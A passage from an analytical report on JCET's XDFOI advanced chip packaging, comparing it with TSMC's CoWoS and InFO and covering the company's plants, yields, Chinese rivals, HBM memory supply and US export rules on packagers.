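JCET still has not named an XDFOI customer, but its account of where demand comes from has changed. In January 2023 it stressed international customers. At the October 2025 meeting, its managers described Chinese companies that had relied on imported chips and were starting to design their own for local data centres. They said this demand had only just begun and expected it to drive advanced packaging in China for several years. Future buyers of JCET's 2.5D packages may therefore be mostly Chinese, in which case foreign customers' approval will be less useful as a check on quality.

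### Optical engines and new plants

One product, an optical engine, has a clear link to XDFOI. An optical engine is a small assembly that converts electrical signals into light and back. It contains a photonic die, which handles the light, and an electronic die, which drives the photonic die. Data centres usually put these parts in a plug-in module at the edge of a circuit board, so electrical signals must cross the board to reach them. In co-packaged optics (CPO), the engine sits on the same substrate as the processor or network switch. This makes the electrical path much shorter, which saves power and allows higher data rates.

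庄 and 何 reported in May 2026 that JCET had used XDFOI to build a silicon optical engine, and that samples had passed a customer's validation. They also reported that JCET was developing an interposer that combines ordinary silicon wiring with photonic dies. Validation is progress, but it does not mean the customer has placed an order. When an investor asked in October 2025 when JCET's work on co-packaged optics and glass substrates would bring in revenue, the managers said only that they would prepare in line with the market and customers' needs.

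Kaiyuan also reported the successful samples, but this adds little independent support because both brokers recommend buying JCET's shares and rely heavily on the company's own account of its technology. 庄 and 何 repeat JCET's launch claims about performance, reliability and cost, also without measurements.

JCET planned to spend RMB 9.98 billion on fixed assets in 2026, about a quarter of its 2025 revenue, which suggests that it expects large demand. Its plan for 2025 was RMB 8.5 billion, but Kaiyuan's financial tables list capital expenditure of RMB 6.3 billion for that year. The two figures may not cover exactly the same items.

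Only part of the US$1.4bn capex can go to XDFOI. *JCET sets US$1.4bn capex for AI packaging expansion* (Li, 2026) lists automotive electronics and some mainstream packaging among the uses of the money, alongside advanced packaging for AI. In 2026 JCET also opened another factory in Jiangyin, at its Chengdong site, aimed at power modules for AI systems and at CPO (Li, 2026, *JCET opens 3D packaging plant to target AI power modules, CPO demand*).

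JCET's largest new project is a RMB 7.8 billion plant in Lingang, a development zone in Shanghai. *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant* (Li, 2026) reports that it will serve AI computing and other high-performance chips, high-density memory, and automotive electronics. JCET has not said how much of the capacity will be for XDFOI. It plans two phases, and Shen reports that the first, which covers construction and equipment, is due to be completed in the second half of 2028.

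JCET's share price rose so sharply around the announcement that stock-exchange rules required a statement. At the close on 25 June 2026, the shares stood at about 113 times earnings, compared with a one-month average of 66 for its industry. In the statement, JCET warned investors that late equipment or slow customer validation could delay the increase in output. JCET Microelectronics opened in 2024 and did not report stable volume production until 2026. If Lingang takes about as long, it will not add much to JCET's output until around 2030.

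## How XDFOI compares with CoWoS and InFO, and what analysts say about the gap

The fairest comparisons are between packages with the same kind of interposer: XDFOI-O with CoWoS-R and InFO_oS (polymer), XDFOI-T with CoWoS-S (silicon), and XDFOI-B with CoWoS-L (silicon bridges). The phone version of InFO is a different kind of product.

| Package | Line/space (µm) | RDLs | Microbump pitch (µm) | Largest interposer (reticles) | HBM stacks | Volume production | Named products |
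|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XDFOI-O | 2/2 or 1.5/2.5 | 6 | 40 | 2.3; 4.9 planned for 2024 | | 2023, by JCET's account of XDFOI as a whole | |
| CoWoS-R | 2/2 | | | 3.3 (test vehicle) | 8 (test vehicle) | | |
| InFO_oS | 2/2 | 5 (test vehicle) | | 2.5 (test vehicle) | | | |
| XDFOI-T | | | | 3; 3.5 in development | | Small volumes, 2026 | |
| CoWoS-S | about 0.2/0.2 | | 45 | 3.3 | 8 | By 2016 | Nvidia P100, V100, A100 |
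| XDFOI-B | | | | 5.5; 8 in development | | Small volumes, 2026 | |
| CoWoS-L | under 1 in the bridges | | | 5.5; 14 planned for 2028 | 20 planned for 2028 | 2024 | |

Empty cells mark missing figures. The reticle figures for XDFOI-O are converted from JCET's 44 mm and 65 mm squares. The line/space and bump pitch for CoWoS-S come from the early Xilinx product, and newer products may have finer dimensions. TSMC does not say which interposer its 5.5-reticle package uses, but it is almost certainly CoWoS-L, because CoWoS-S had reached only 3.3 reticles by 2025.

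The table omits monthly capacity because JCET publishes no figure for XDFOI and TSMC gives only a growth rate. According to The Tribune's *taiwan tsmc unveils advanced packaging breakthroughs and 2nm roadmap at symposium*, TSMC expects its capacity for CoWoS and SoIC, its 3D stacking process, to grow by more than 80 per cent a year through 2027, which would more than triple capacity in two years.

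### Wiring density

JCET and TSMC give the same line width and spacing for their polymer packages, 2/2 µm. A cross-section from Yang and colleagues shows JCET's 1.5 µm lines with 2.5 µm gaps, so at least one sample had wiring this fine. JCET's 40 µm bump pitch is finer than the 45 µm that Ahmad and colleagues report for Intel's Granite Rapids processors, although Intel has since validated a pitch of about 36 µm on a test package with two reticles of silicon.

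JCET looks weaker on layer count. Its published maximum is six RDLs, while TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that ASE offers up to 12 in its equivalent package. Ahmad and colleagues describe a Marvell design that connects a processor to HBM through a polymer interposer with nine routing layers at 2/2 µm. By a simple count, six layers can fit the signal wires of an HBM4 stack, but these newer designs suggest that six may be too few in practice. Faster memory needs extra power connections, which take space from the signals. This part of the gap is inferred from old figures, and JCET may have added layers since 2023.

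The gap is unknown for the silicon versions, XDFOI-T and XDFOI-B, because JCET has published no wiring dimensions for them. The silicon versions matter most for HBM because, as Ahmad and colleagues note, coarser polymer wiring makes the layout harder. XDFOI-O can match CoWoS-R without being a substitute for the packages that most leading AI accelerators use.

### Package size

JCET has nearly caught up with TSMC's current package sizes. By December 2026 it was making silicon interposers of 3 reticles, compared with 3.3 for CoWoS-S, and bridge packages of 5.5 reticles, the same size TSMC (2026) reports for its largest CoWoS in production. These are the companies' own figures, and JCET was producing only small volumes.

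JCET's silicon interposer has grown quickly. In 2024, Chen and colleagues at JCET studied solder bumps by simulating an interposer of only 24 by 16 mm, or 0.45 reticles, which they called representative. They wanted to relieve the stress between the interposer and the substrate, which gets worse as the interposer grows, and they included a picture of a bump that had cracked in a reliability test. In the simulation, stretching the round bumps into ovals reduced the stress. The results favour the longest oval, 60 by 140 µm, although the paper's conclusion names a rounder one. A 3-reticle interposer has almost seven times the area of the simulated one, so JCET must have found a workable way to manage the stress, but it has not published reliability results at the larger size.

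TSMC took longer to cover the same range of sizes. According to TechPowerUp, CoWoS-S grew from 1.5 reticles and four HBM stacks in 2016 to 3.3 reticles and eight stacks by 2025. JCET's faster progress is plausible because a latecomer can learn from published work and buy equipment that did not exist in 2016.

In 2023, the size JCET was planning was also close to what TSMC had already built. JCET planned a 4,225 mm² module for 2024, while Hu and other TSMC engineers demonstrated an interposer of about 4,000 mm², or 4.7 reticles.

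The gap may soon widen again. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with about ten large computing dies and 20 HBM stacks. Focus Taiwan reports that a version with 24 stacks is due in 2029. The largest XDFOI package JCET has discussed is the 8-reticle bridge version, and JCET has given no production date for it.

### Yield and volume

Jun He, a TSMC vice-president, told an industry summit in August 2026 that yields on the 5.5-reticle package were consistently above 98 per cent across several customers' AI products, and as high as 99 per cent for some (TrendForce, 2026). JCET has not published a production yield for any version of XDFOI, so the gap in yield is unknown.

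Even a small difference in yield would be expensive. Suppose each package contains dies and memory worth $5,000. At a yield of 98 per cent, failed packages add about $100 to the cost of each good one. At 90 per cent, the figure Focus Taiwan gives for Intel's EMIB-T, they add about $560. A packager with the lower yield would have to charge about $450 less per package or offer something the customer could not get elsewhere.

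The gap in volume is certainly large, but its size has to be inferred. TSMC has made CoWoS-L in volume since 2024, while JCET's 2.5D and 3D packages apparently still brought in no noticeable revenue as of October 2025. Small-volume production could mean hundreds of packages a month or many thousands.

### HBM and leading customers

TSMC has packaged HBM with Nvidia's processors for about a decade. JCET has not named an XDFOI product that includes HBM or a customer for one, and its experience with HBM is unknown. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Dominance* (2023) says XDFOI integrates logic dies with HBM through TSVs, RDLs and microbumps, but this describes what the technology is for and does not show that JCET had shipped such a package.

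The same article offers indirect evidence about customers. When CoWoS ran short in 2023, Nvidia looked for second and third suppliers, and ASE and Amkor won part of the work. TrendForce reports no orders for JCET. Quality may not have been the reason, since a Chinese packager would have been an awkward choice for Nvidia while Washington was restricting sales of AI chips to China.

JCET would have learned a lot from packaging Nvidia's chips, because a demanding customer tests its supplier's process, reports the failures and orders enough packages for the supplier to correct those failures. JCET will probably have to learn from Chinese AI companies instead, and their orders have so far been smaller.

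### What analysts say

Unlike most analysts, TrendForce discusses XDFOI by name. In a 2023 article, it grouped XDFOI with packages from ASE and Amkor as rivals to CoWoS and argued that the packaging companies remained competitive. It expected TSMC to concentrate on the best products of companies such as Nvidia and AMD, while ASE, Amkor and JCET packaged chips below that level. XDFOI was therefore an alternative to CoWoS for some products, but TrendForce did not call it an equal.

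In July 2026, Ahmad and colleagues at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis called Intel's EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI accelerators. EMIB-T puts silicon bridges with TSVs inside the package substrate. The analysts expect Google to use it in a future AI processor. They also think that it still trails CoWoS in several respects, including the capacitors that steady the power supply, and that TSMC benefits from years of volume production.

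This judgment implies that XDFOI ranks lower, but not much more, because it comes from a review of one conference, where Intel presented 12 papers and TSMC three. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Intel or TSMC also has different alternatives.

Leon Liao's June 2026 essay, *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush*, listed gaps in China's yield control, HBM integration, interposer capacity, advanced substrates, heat management and high-end customers. He wrote that China still lacked a mature platform comparable to CoWoS. Liao was judging Chinese packagers in general, not JCET specifically, and he relied on Chinese press reports and gave no measurements. JCET does not publish its yields, HBM results or customer names, which fits three of the gaps on his list.

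TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) also covers China as a whole. It suggests that Chinese AI chip companies could get reasonable yields and large volumes from older process nodes by using advanced packaging to join smaller dies. Smaller dies would improve silicon yield, but each extra die adds joints and wiring that the packager has to get right. Good packaging is therefore more valuable to a country with poor access to new nodes, even if its packagers are not the best in the world.

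### Chinese competitors

JCET is mainland China's largest packager overall, but it does not necessarily lead in 2.5D. Liao reports that the Chinese press regards SJ Semiconductor, a more specialised company, as one of the mainland's more mature 2.5D producers. Li (2026) reports in *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* that SJ has started building a RMB 10 billion 3D packaging plant in Lingang. JCET's planned Shanghai plant is in the same development zone.

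Tongfu Microelectronics has worked for years with AMD, a well-known customer for high-performance chips. JCET has not announced a customer like that for XDFOI. Liao also cites reports that a 3nm product with several dies, packaged at Tongfu's plant in Penang, Malaysia, had passed validation. As with JCET's 4nm announcements, the node doesn't show how advanced the packaging is.

Many other Chinese packaging firms are also expanding. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly ten large projects announced between May and July 2026, worth almost RMB 40 billion in total. Forehope alone plans to spend RMB 10.3 billion over eight years on a site that will include 2.5D packaging. By September, the expansion had spread from the largest packagers to specialist firms and chiplet start-ups, according to *20 of China's OSATs push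 into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026).

Some of these plants may never make advanced packages in volume, and several projects in TrendForce's count are for car chips or ordinary memory. Still, JCET's Lingang plant will face a much more crowded market when it opens than XDFOI did in 2021. Chinese customers will be able to compare suppliers, which may eventually produce better public evidence about yield and price.

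### Whether memory is the tighter limit

Better packaging would not help a Chinese AI company that lacked memory chips to package. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the main constraint on Huawei's Ascend AI processors. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors at about eight stacks each. They expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025.

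After that, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, the type of memory inside HBM. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C processors. They thought China's foundries could supply dies for more than 5 million of them. If they were right, packagers would have had at most about 25,000 a month to assemble in 2026, and more XDFOI capacity would not have increased that number.

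By June 2026, the emphasis had changed, and Li (2026) wrote in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* that China's AI chip race was pushing the bottleneck into advanced packaging and testing. Both accounts could have been right when written, since more HBM would give packagers more work. But the SemiAnalysis figure for 2026 is a forecast, and without CXMT's actual output it is hard to tell whether memory or packaging is the tighter limit now. XDFOI packages without HBM, such as those for some CPUs and network chips, are not limited by HBM supply.

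JCET may also help relieve the shortage. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu were building capacity for the TSV and stacking steps that turn CXMT's memory wafers into HBM. This business would be separate from XDFOI, but its success would create more demand for packages that use HBM.

### How US export rules treat packagers

The US government brought packagers directly into its AI chip controls on 16 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes a loophole that chiplet packaging makes possible. A customer could order dies just below the size that attracts a foundry's attention, then hire a packager to build them into a product that exceeds the legal limits.

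The rule covers logic dies made at the 16/14nm generation or newer. When a foundry or packager exports one, the US government presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip, which needs a licence. An exporter can overcome this presumption in three ways:

- The designer of the chip has US approval or authorisation.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside China and other listed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
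- An approved packager does the work and confirms the same thing.

The transistor limit applies to the whole package. To estimate the total, the exporter multiplies the area of each die by the transistor density of its process node, then adds the results. At an illustrative density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a package with one 160 mm² die would have 16 billion transistors and pass, while a package with two would have 32 billion and fail. For packages without HBM, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

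JCET cannot become an approved packager under this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, on the grounds that it might face pressure to give foundries false information. This also rules out JCET's subsidiaries in Singapore and Korea. The original list of 24 companies, including TSMC, ASE and Amkor, was unchanged in June 2025, according to the bureau's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025).

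The rule still allows JCET to package 4nm dies. An approved designer overcomes the presumption no matter who packages the chip, so JCET can package that designer's phone processors, for example. The original list of 33 approved designers includes Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. A chip that actually exceeds the performance limits is still controlled.

Before 13 April 2026, the rule treated designers based in Taiwan and many US-allied countries as authorised if they agreed to supply information for reports to the US government. From that date, they also had to apply for approval, and their temporary status would last only 180 days from the application. Smaller foreign designers without approval would then have a reason to choose ASE or Amkor over JCET.

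The rule affects Chinese designers more, because they cannot get approval either. If TSMC or Samsung makes their advanced dies, the foundry or an approved packager has to assemble them, unless the exporter obtains a licence. The Chinese AI companies that JCET expects to drive demand will therefore mostly have to bring it dies from Chinese foundries. The rule's wording also covers transfers within a country, but the US government has far less practical control over dies that a Chinese foundry delivers to a Chinese packager. Sales of XDFOI for AI processors thus depend heavily on how many good dies those foundries can make, and on memory from CXMT.
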